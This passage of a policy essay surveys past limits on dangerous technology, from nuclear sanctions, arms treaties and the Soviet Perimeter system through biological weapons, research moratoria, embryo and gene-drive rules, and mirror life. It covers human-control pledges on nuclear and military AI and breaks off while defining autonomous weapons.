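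The United States tried to use the snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members objected that a country that had left the agreement could not use it, and the attempt failed.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany began the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes a week later. The sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the option to restore them would have expired.

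The restored resolutions demand that Iran suspend all enrichment. The Western governments therefore considered the limit to have fallen from 3.67% to zero, at a time when inspectors could not enter the bombed plants.

Russia and China say that the three European governments had no right to use the snapback and that the sanctions are not in force. In September 2026 both countries again rejected the legitimacy of the UN committee meant to oversee the sanctions, which effectively stopped its work, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). China still seems to support the aim of the sanctions, since it agreed with the United States that month that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

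Inspections have not recovered either. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Six days after that report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling". By then, inspectors had been without access to the bombed sites for 17 months (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

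The snapback worked as intended, since no veto could stop it. But ports and banks still have to carry out the sanctions, and two permanent members of the Security Council tell theirs not to. The penalty could also be used only once, and the governments that used it have few peaceful threats left. Inspectors reported each breach for as long as Iran admitted them. The agreement began to fail when another party left it while Iran was complying.

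### Limits with a way out

Governments are more willing to agree to a limit that has an expiry date or a withdrawal clause, because they will accept for ten years a limit they would refuse to make permanent. These terms also make clear in advance when or how the limit may end. In Iran's case, the European governments had to use the snapback before the October 2025 deadline or lose the ability to use it.

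The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites, and suspended the notice with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it needed to wait only that last day, and left. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The remaining members have never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid. A government can lawfully obtain nuclear technology as a member and then leave, so the treaty protects other countries partly by giving them three months' warning.

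The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. It permitted one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year if Washington did too, but the two governments signed nothing. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without any cap for the first time in over half a century, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The latest US-China summit ends with Xi and Trump claiming progress* (2026) noted.

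### Perimeter and the last people in the bunker

Soviet planners in the early 1980s feared that American missiles could kill the leadership in Moscow before it could order a reply. Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", entered service in 1985 to make retaliation possible even then. The journalist David Hoffman, in a 2009 book on the Soviet arms race, and Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, described it as less automatic than the popular image of a machine that would destroy America by itself.

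By their accounts, the military leadership first had to activate Perimeter in a crisis. The system then used light, seismic and radiation sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and checked whether it had lost contact with the commanders in Moscow. If both conditions were met, the authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

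Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear launch system, used conditions fixed in advance to permit a launch, whereas a termination condition uses them to stop a machine. Commanders switched the system on, and officers made the final launch. Hoffman found that Soviet planners had considered and rejected a version without the officers. It is less clear how free the officers were to refuse, because the public record rests on a handful of insiders. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on duty.

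Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on a warning that may be false. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not deter the Americans. Sensors and communications can also fail.

The best-known argument for keeping a person involved comes from September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would start a war with five missiles and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had set off the warning. This is one case, and a different officer might have passed the warning on.

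Some analysts have called for more automation. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both worked in American military education, proposed an AI-based response system, arguing that faster and stealthier missiles would leave a president too little time to decide. No American administration has adopted the idea.

### Promises of human control

The American, British and French governments all promised in writing in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In June, Britain promised to maintain "human political control" over its nuclear weapons however it used AI. In a joint paper for that summer's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three governments promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The American nuclear policy review used similar words in October. The word "informing" makes the promise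 broad, because it covers the systems a president relies on to know whether an attack is under way.

Congress has been more cautious about writing this into law. A bill introduced in April 2023 by Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others would have denied money to any system that launched a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. A defence act of December 2024 did make it American policy, with no penalty attached, that AI should not undermine the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. An October 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration had also forbidden using AI to bypass existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

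China had resisted a public declaration until Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said both men agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). China's written account contained the same commitment. The agreement had taken a year of diplomacy, according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank CNAS.

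Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the principle "straightforward" and a good place to start. He also said that neither country had been about to hand its weapons to AI, as The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. The statement therefore required little change from either side, which probably helped them to agree. It was also narrower than the Western promises of 2022, because it covered the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind that decision.

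Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The main source for what they agreed is the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who described it on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving at least two different limits. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by "SI", the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". He then said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first limit would cover a drone choosing its route, whereas the reach of the second depends on what counts as major. Under both, a human need only be "involved", which is weaker than requiring a human to decide.

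China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi's more general remark that AI should always remain under human control. The account does not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons, and it presents the remark as Xi's view rather than an agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

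Bessent's report of what the two leaders said may well be accurate, but it is hard to hold one country to the other's oral account. The Lima statement is still the clearest text on nuclear launch that the two countries share. Both countries had also declined to join a broader declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

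### What could verify such a promise

Neither satellites nor inspectors can establish whether software would launch a missile without a human decision, though satellites can count missile silos and New START let inspectors count the warheads on a missile. The code is part of the command network, which governments guard more closely than almost anything else because a rival who understood the network might learn how to disable it. Even a government willing to show its code could replace it after the inspectors left.

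Checks on people and equipment might work better than checks on software. A government can more easily demonstrate that two officers in a launch centre must turn separate keys by hand than how a program behaves. Governments could show each other such arrangements, invite observers to drills, and describe which parts of their warning systems use AI. These steps would help a government prove it is keeping its promise, but would do much less to expose one that had built a second, hidden route to launch, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

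In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. These could help after a malfunction, when a government urgently wants to persuade its rival that the cause was machine error, but they provide no way to check compliance beforehand.

Self-interest may be a better safeguard than any inspection. A leader who lets a machine launch nuclear weapons gives up control over the most important decision a government can make, and even the Soviet planners who feared a surprise attack kept officers in the bunker. This is a reason to expect governments to keep the narrow promise made in Lima, but it offers less reassurance about warning systems. If an AI system reports 200 incoming missiles and a president has six minutes to respond, a human still makes the decision, but a false alarm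 like the one Petrov caught could reach the president without anyone questioning it.

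## Biology, 1972 to 2026: a weapons ban without inspectors and pauses on research

Nuclear inspectors can look for ground tremors, radioactive dust and large enrichment plants. A biological weapons programme may show none of these, because a tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Governments nevertheless banned the whole class of weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Biologists have since set limits on their own research, in some cases before anyone could do the work they ruled out.

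### A ban by purpose

Members of the convention promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The convention doesn't list forbidden germs, so a laboratory may keep a flask of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but ordering a tonne of them for use against an enemy would break the treaty.

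A list of banned organisms would have been easier to check, but it would have gone out of date. The ban by purpose covers organisms that nobody could have named in 1972, including those that genetic engineers later learned to make. Its drawback is that a flask of bacteria, unlike a land mine in a warehouse, is weak evidence of a violation, because someone would still have to establish what the bacteria were for.

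The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to check whether countries comply. Britain, which proposed the treaty, wanted the UN secretary-general to investigate complaints that a country had used biological weapons. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspections, and the United States did not insist on them. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The United States had decided to give them up whatever other countries did, so it could accept a treaty that it had no means of verifying.

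A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. No member tried this until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the council's other ten members abstained.

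### What the Soviet Union hid

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that claimed to make medicines and vaccines, did much of the work. By the late 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. In 1992, 13 years after the outbreak, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then found that, on one day in April 1979, most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

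Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up the sites and tried to waste the visitors' time, but the experts left convinced they had seen a weapons programme. Russia agreed to further visits in 1992 but never opened its military laboratories, and the visits stopped within a few years.

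### The protocol that failed in 2001

BWC members began negotiating a system of checks in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would have made short visits to a random selection of them, and a member could have demanded an investigation of a suspected breach.

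In July 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft and said that no rewording would save it. American officials argued that a country that was cheating would leave its weapons laboratory off its declaration or clean the tanks before inspectors arrived, while honest countries would expose drug companies' trade secrets and their own research into defences against germ attacks. Supporters replied that inspections do not have to catch every cheat, because having to keep staff, records and equipment consistent with a cover story makes cheating harder and riskier. The 1991 visits to Biopreparat partly support both sides, because the hosts hid the evidence but could not conceal the programme. However, the visitors already had a defector's account of what to look for.

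The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a ban by purpose that has inspectors, and they have watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles. But a chemical arsenal usually consists of many tonnes of material, which inspectors can measure, while a biological arsenal can be grown from a very small stock.

American opposition ended the negotiations, but other disputes had slowed them. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western controls on exports of biological equipment, and Western governments refused. The same dispute was still holding up agreement in 2026.

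### The talks in Geneva

In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to reconsider verification and six other subjects. Every delegation in the group has a veto, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the specialist Richard Guthrie. The December 2025 session ended without a final report, when delegates had reached page 21 of the chairman's 29-page draft, as CBW Events reported at the time. An extra session in February 2026 made "modest progress" on its last day but also ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

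By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, either formally or in private consultations. This figure overstates how close they were to a deal, because each paragraph is provisional until everyone accepts the whole report. On the first day of the session, several delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted in private. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. On exports, some states wanted easier access to biological materials and technology, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains.

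The draft would create a body to review scientific developments, a second to organise international assistance, and an open-ended group for further talks on verification. Even if adopted in full, it would not create any inspectors. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that failure could send the process back to "square one". Some delegates have begun to ask whether they could do more under the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons.

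The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the group that the convention still has no way to verify compliance. He also said that advances such as artificial intelligence are making the means to develop these weapons easier to obtain, a danger AI companies have tried to address with their own limits (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)).

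Guthrie credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. Some of that restraint must also be because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that releases them.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, postponed an experiment after colleagues worried that bacteria carrying genes from a monkey virus might escape and cause cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off from experiments that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and from experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

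The signatories included several of the people best able to do these experiments, and they promised to stop too, but they had no legal power over anyone else. The halt was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had a way to contain them. Researchers are generally thought to have kept to it.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and replaced the halt with precautions graded by risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them, and the participants agreed that a few kinds of experiment should not go ahead. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines that were binding on the institutions it funded.

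Some people outside science thought researchers should not settle the matter among themselves. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments. A panel of residents questioned scientists for months and recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards. The city lifted the moratorium in February 1977.

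Tests showed that the weakened bacteria survived poorly in the human gut, and years of experiments produced no known outbreak. NIH relaxed its national guidelines from 1978 onwards, and by 1982 it had replaced the outright prohibitions with case-by-case review and exempted most routine work. The guidelines are still in force after half a century, but in August 2026 NIH proposed a replacement. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would cover all biohazards while cutting red tape for low-risk research. The current rules apply to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, whereas the draft would also cover natural germs that cause human disease, according to a comparison by NIH (2026).

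### Whether Asilomar was a success

Asilomar's admirers point out that scientists stopped profitable lines of research before any accident, and that the halt ended when they had said it would. The rules then became looser as evidence arrived. Researchers have a strong reason to oppose restrictions from the start if those restrictions can only tighten, so the prospect of later relaxation may have helped make the halt acceptable.

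Critics reply that the moratorium faced little pressure. It lasted about seven months, few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on the same public funders. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists should raise such concerns early, because it would be too late once companies dominated a field. The organisers also kept biological warfare and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, so the meeting settled how to avoid accidents, the question scientists were best placed to answer.

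Asilomar also offers no evidence of whether a voluntary halt would hold when the danger is real and the reward for breaking it is large, because the feared organisms turned out to be much less dangerous than the signatories of the 1974 letter had supposed. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regard the moratorium as a mistake. It could still have been a sensible precaution, since nobody knew in 1974 that the danger was small.

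### Pausing gain-of-function research

In 2011 two research teams announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to halt such work for 60 days, and they kept the halt going for a year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the American government introduced new rules for the work a month after the halt ended.

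This kind of work became known as gain-of-function research, a phrase too broad to serve as a limit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), geneticists use the phrase for any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and such changes happen constantly in nature. Each American policy has therefore had to specify which gains it covers.

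In October 2014, after safety lapses at several federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the air. Testing natural strains was exempt unless it was likely to have the same effect, and officials could make exceptions for work that was urgent for public health or national security. The pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later allowed 10 of them to resume.

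In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review by a committee in the health department. The committee would examine proposals to enhance any germ that could already cause a pandemic, or might be able to after the work. It depended on the funding agency to send it cases, and by early 2022 it had examined only three. Officials could say that few projects met the definition for review, while critics suspected that the agencies were applying it too narrowly.

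The definition of gain-of-function research became a political dispute during the Covid-19 pandemic. Senators accused NIH of funding such research on bat viruses in Wuhan, China. NIH replied that the work fell outside the policy because nobody had shown that those viruses could infect people. Both statements could be true, since the senators were using the broad scientific meaning and NIH the regulatory one.

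| Measure | Research covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 pause | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air | No new federal funding |
| December 2017 framework | Enhancing germs that could cause a pandemic | Committee review before funding |
| May 2024 policy | A wider range of risky experiments | More reviews, due to begin on 6 May 2025 |
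| May 2025 executive order | "Dangerous" gain-of-function research | Funding suspended until a new policy |
| July 2026 policy | Seven kinds of outcome, for any harmful biological agent | Federal funding banned |

The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes the 2024 policy as an expansion of special reviews. On 5 May 2025, one day before universities were due to start applying the policy, President Trump signed an order to replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave officials 120 days to write a successor, and they missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told *Reason* (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

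NIH suspended research that might fall under the order. About 40 projects stopped in 2025, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so some scientists thought it was a poor fit for a rule about pandemics.

### The American funding ban of July 2026

The replacement finally appeared on 28 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or transmissible, weakening a vaccine's effect, and recreating an extinct germ. The ban applies only if the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

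The policy has most of what a bright line needs to work. Scientists must declare in writing whether their research is covered. If a study unexpectedly crosses the line, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A single independent body reviews borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that research is not covered. Those who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under a fraud law that lets whistleblowers sue and keep part of the proceeds, so a scientist's colleagues have a financial reason to report a false declaration.

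The definition is weaker because a footnote says that the possible benefits of some research should be weighed against its possible harm, so officials still have to judge the circumstances. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, said that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, objected that the broad categories would impede the country's response to future outbreaks. A narrower list would have addressed some of these complaints, but it would also have missed any germ its drafters didn't think of. The BWC avoided that problem by banning a purpose.

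The ban applies only to federal money. The policy encourages institutions that take no federal money to adopt similar controls, but the government says it needs new legislation to stop privately funded work, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* also reported. Purely computational research remains allowed unless it involves a foreign country or institution that the United States lists as a concern.

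The policy gives agencies 120 days in one place and 180 in another to explain how they will apply it, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. Research suspended in 2025 stays suspended until the guidance and the review body are ready, according to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. For some laboratories, a temporary pause has lasted well over a year without anyone deciding whether their work is dangerous.

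### Fourteen days

The limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory is much easier to apply. An American ethics board proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, and a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, six years after the first IVF baby was born. Parliament made the limit law in 1990.

At around 14 days a faint band of cells, the primitive streak, appears and marks where the body's main axis will form. Before then an embryo can split into twins, so some philosophers argued that it was not yet one individual. It also has no nervous system and cannot feel pain. None of this convinced people who believed that an embryo deserves full protection from fertilisation, or those who thought useful research should continue for longer. Warnock's committee wanted a compromise that both groups could recognise, and she later defended the number partly by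 saying that anyone can count to 14.

The British statute turns a biological event into a bright line. It forbids anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, and it treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, so a scientist cannot defend a 15-day experiment by arguing that the embryo was developing slowly. A public regulator licenses and inspects the laboratories, and a breach can bring up to ten years in prison.

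About a dozen countries adopted a similar limit in law, and others put it in guidelines. For decades the limit hardly restricted research, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much longer than a week. In May 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York reported that they had kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. They ended their experiments because of the limit, the first time it had stopped research that might otherwise have continued.

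Scientists began pushing almost immediately to extend the 14-day limit because they wanted to study the third and fourth weeks of development, when many miscarriages and birth defects begin. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many universities and journals follow, removed growth beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research and recommended case-by-case review after public discussion. A Dutch government advisory council proposed a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's regulator did the same in November 2024, though only Parliament can change the limit there.

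Opponents of an extension argue that scientists accepted the limit only while they were unable to exceed it. If it moves to 28 days because researchers can now culture embryos for longer, they say, the same argument could be used to extend it again. Supporters answer that Warnock's committee weighed benefits against moral concerns using the knowledge of 1984, and that a later generation may do so again. They can also argue that the rule served its main purpose of letting embryo research proceed with public consent for three decades.

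Researchers can now assemble stem cells into structures that resemble an early embryo, without using an egg or sperm. By 2023 some of these models looked much like an embryo of about 14 days, although the cells had been developing for only about a week. The models have no day of fertilisation from which to count the days, and the British law was not written for them. The International Society for Stem Cell Research has set limits on what scientists may do with them, and bars anyone from placing one in a womb.

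### Gene drives

Releasing a gene drive could affect every country where a species lives, whereas growing an embryo for one day too long affects a single laboratory. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the other, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Researchers hope to use drives to wipe out malaria-carrying mosquitoes or make them unable to spread the disease.

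In principle, a small release can spread a gene drive through nearly a whole population. Suppose that one mosquito in 100 carries a drive that always copies itself and does its carriers no harm, and that the insects mate at random. A young mosquito lacks the drive only if both parents lack it, so the share without it falls from 99% to 98% (0.99 × 0.99) in one generation and to 96% in two. The drive reaches 28% of mosquitoes after five generations, 72% after seven and over 99% after nine. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay rare. Real drives copy themselves less reliably, and insects can evolve resistance, but an effective drive could still cross a border long before governments had finished debating it.

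More than 160 organisations therefore campaigned for a moratorium before the first release, and asked for one in December 2016 at a meeting of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main UN treaty on wildlife and ecosystems. Its members decide by consensus, and they did not agree. They rejected the idea again in November 2018, partly because several African governments wanted to keep the option of using gene drives as a possible way to fight malaria. In the text they adopted instead, they called for caution, case-by-case risk assessment and, "where appropriate", the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities. A government that wants to release a drive can plausibly claim to have met all these conditions.

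In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups, narrowly voted down a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. The moratorium would not have been legally binding, but funders and regulators might have followed it.

Individual governments can still stop work within their borders. In August 2025 Burkina Faso suspended the Target Malaria project, whose researchers hope eventually to use gene drives, shortly after they released modified mosquitoes that carried no drive. No one had released an engineered gene drive into the wild by the end of that year.

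Some scientists have tried to build the limit into the organism. Kevin Esvelt, who helped propose gene drives based on modern gene editing, later said he had been wrong to suggest self-sustaining ones for conservation. He and his colleagues designed the "daisy-chain" drive, which is split into several parts. Each part helps the next one spread, but nothing helps the first, so it becomes rarer with each generation. Once it is gone, the next part starts to disappear too, until the whole drive stops spreading. Other designs spread only if carriers exceed a certain share of the population, so a drive carried by a few escaped insects would die out.

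The limits built into self-limiting gene drives are termination conditions, like the 1907 one-hour limit on drifting mines, and no official has to enforce them after release. As with the mines, someone must check beforehand that the mechanism works, and mutations have many chances to break it in a living population. A self-limiting drive is also less useful against malaria across a continent, because health workers would have to keep releasing more insects. The people with the most to gain from a drive may therefore prefer one without a stopping mechanism.

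### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. Living things build proteins from left-handed components and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

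In December 2024 an international group of scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, along with a much longer technical report. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), they feared that such bacteria could evade immune defences and cause disease in people, animals and plants. The group asked scientists not to create mirror life until there was "compelling evidence for reassurance" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*). Unlike the 1974 letter, the proposal does not suggest that the halt will be short. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to proceed, and much of the evidence would have to come from studying parts of the organism that scientists are asked not to make.

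*Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that some of the signatories had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and that the group believed no one was still trying to create mirror bacteria. Scientists gave up the work before any of them could make mirror life, which *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says could be 10 to 30 years away. The history of the 14-day rule suggests that agreement will be easier now than when a laboratory is close to succeeding.

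It is hard to decide how early to stop the research. Individual mirror molecules are harmless compared with a mirror organism, and they may be valuable. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes research into using them as diagnostic tools and sensors. Drug developers like them because the body breaks them down slowly. A possible next step is a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins. It would produce mirror molecules cheaply, but it would also bring a complete mirror organism much closer.

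A ban on finished mirror organisms would still allow useful chemistry, and "no mirror bacteria" is as clear as Schelling's "no gas". But a laboratory could lawfully complete every step except the last, leaving others little time to react if it went further. A ban on mirror ribosomes would give an earlier warning but would prevent some medical research. In September 2025 *Nature* published a commentary by Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China builds mirror-image enzymes, on whether work on the molecules should stop as well. The commentary appeared just before meetings in Manchester and at the US National Academies on where to draw the red lines, according to the blog post *Mirror Life* (2025).

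Delay is also risky. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that laboratories had built several basic components of mirror-image organisms, including enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material, and that further progress could enable more people to try to build a complete one (BBC Science Focus).

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed first an international code of conduct and promises from scientists and funders, then regulation of the key technologies. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* puts engagement with China first. It argues that the necessary materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy to work, and that an agreement only among American allies could start the competition it was meant to prevent.

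In a first official step, the American policy of July 2026 classified the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes it ineligible for federal money. That September, Huxiu reported that no government had yet banned such research by law. A privately funded American laboratory could therefore still try to make a mirror bacterium, and the policy does not stop a federally funded laboratory from designing one on a computer.

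## Autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026: the attempt at a treaty

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria wanted to stop research before anyone could make them. Campaigners had tried to stop a weapon at a similarly early stage. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning "fully autonomous weapons" before any army had them. These weapons would choose and attack targets without human involvement. *Losing Humanity* argued that a robot could not reliably tell a civilian from a fighter and would never show mercy, and that courts would struggle to hold anyone responsible if it killed the wrong person. The campaigners hoped to repeat the success of the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

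### The American directive

Two days later the US Department of Defense issued its own rules, Directive 3000.09, which require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" makes this a standard rather than a bright line. American diplomats later explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the battlefield, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander who understands a weapon and decides where and when to release it may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody can intervene afterwards.

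The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Guns that defend a crewed ship or base against incoming missiles are exempt if an operator is watching. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when a military need is urgent. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, though people often describe it in one of those ways.

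The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase about human judgment. The new version added the department's ethical principles for AI, set up a working group to help with reviews, and extended the exemption to systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against incoming attacks. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive. A December 2024 act also requires it to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. But the defense secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, which is one reason Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, partly over fully autonomous weapons, mattered.

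### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similar definition and adds that the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape of a tank. The person who activated the weapon does not choose the particular target or know exactly when and where the strike will happen.

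China proposed a much narrower definition in 2018. A weapon had to meet five conditions, including that no human controls it at any stage, that nobody can stop it once it has started, and that it can learn in ways its makers did not expect. No known weapon met all five. China could therefore support a ban on using such weapons, as it did that year, without giving up any it had.

Three weapons show how much depends on the wording. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on many warships, can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the gun's range of about 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so a sailor has no time to approve each burst. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a flying bomb that circles while it waits for a target), dives at enemy radars when they switch on. The third weapon is a small drone whose operator picks out a truck on a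 video screen. If jamming cuts the radio link during the last few hundred metres, the drone's software keeps the truck in view and steers into it.

| Definition | Missile-defence gun | Loitering munition that hunts radars | Drone that finishes its attack alone |
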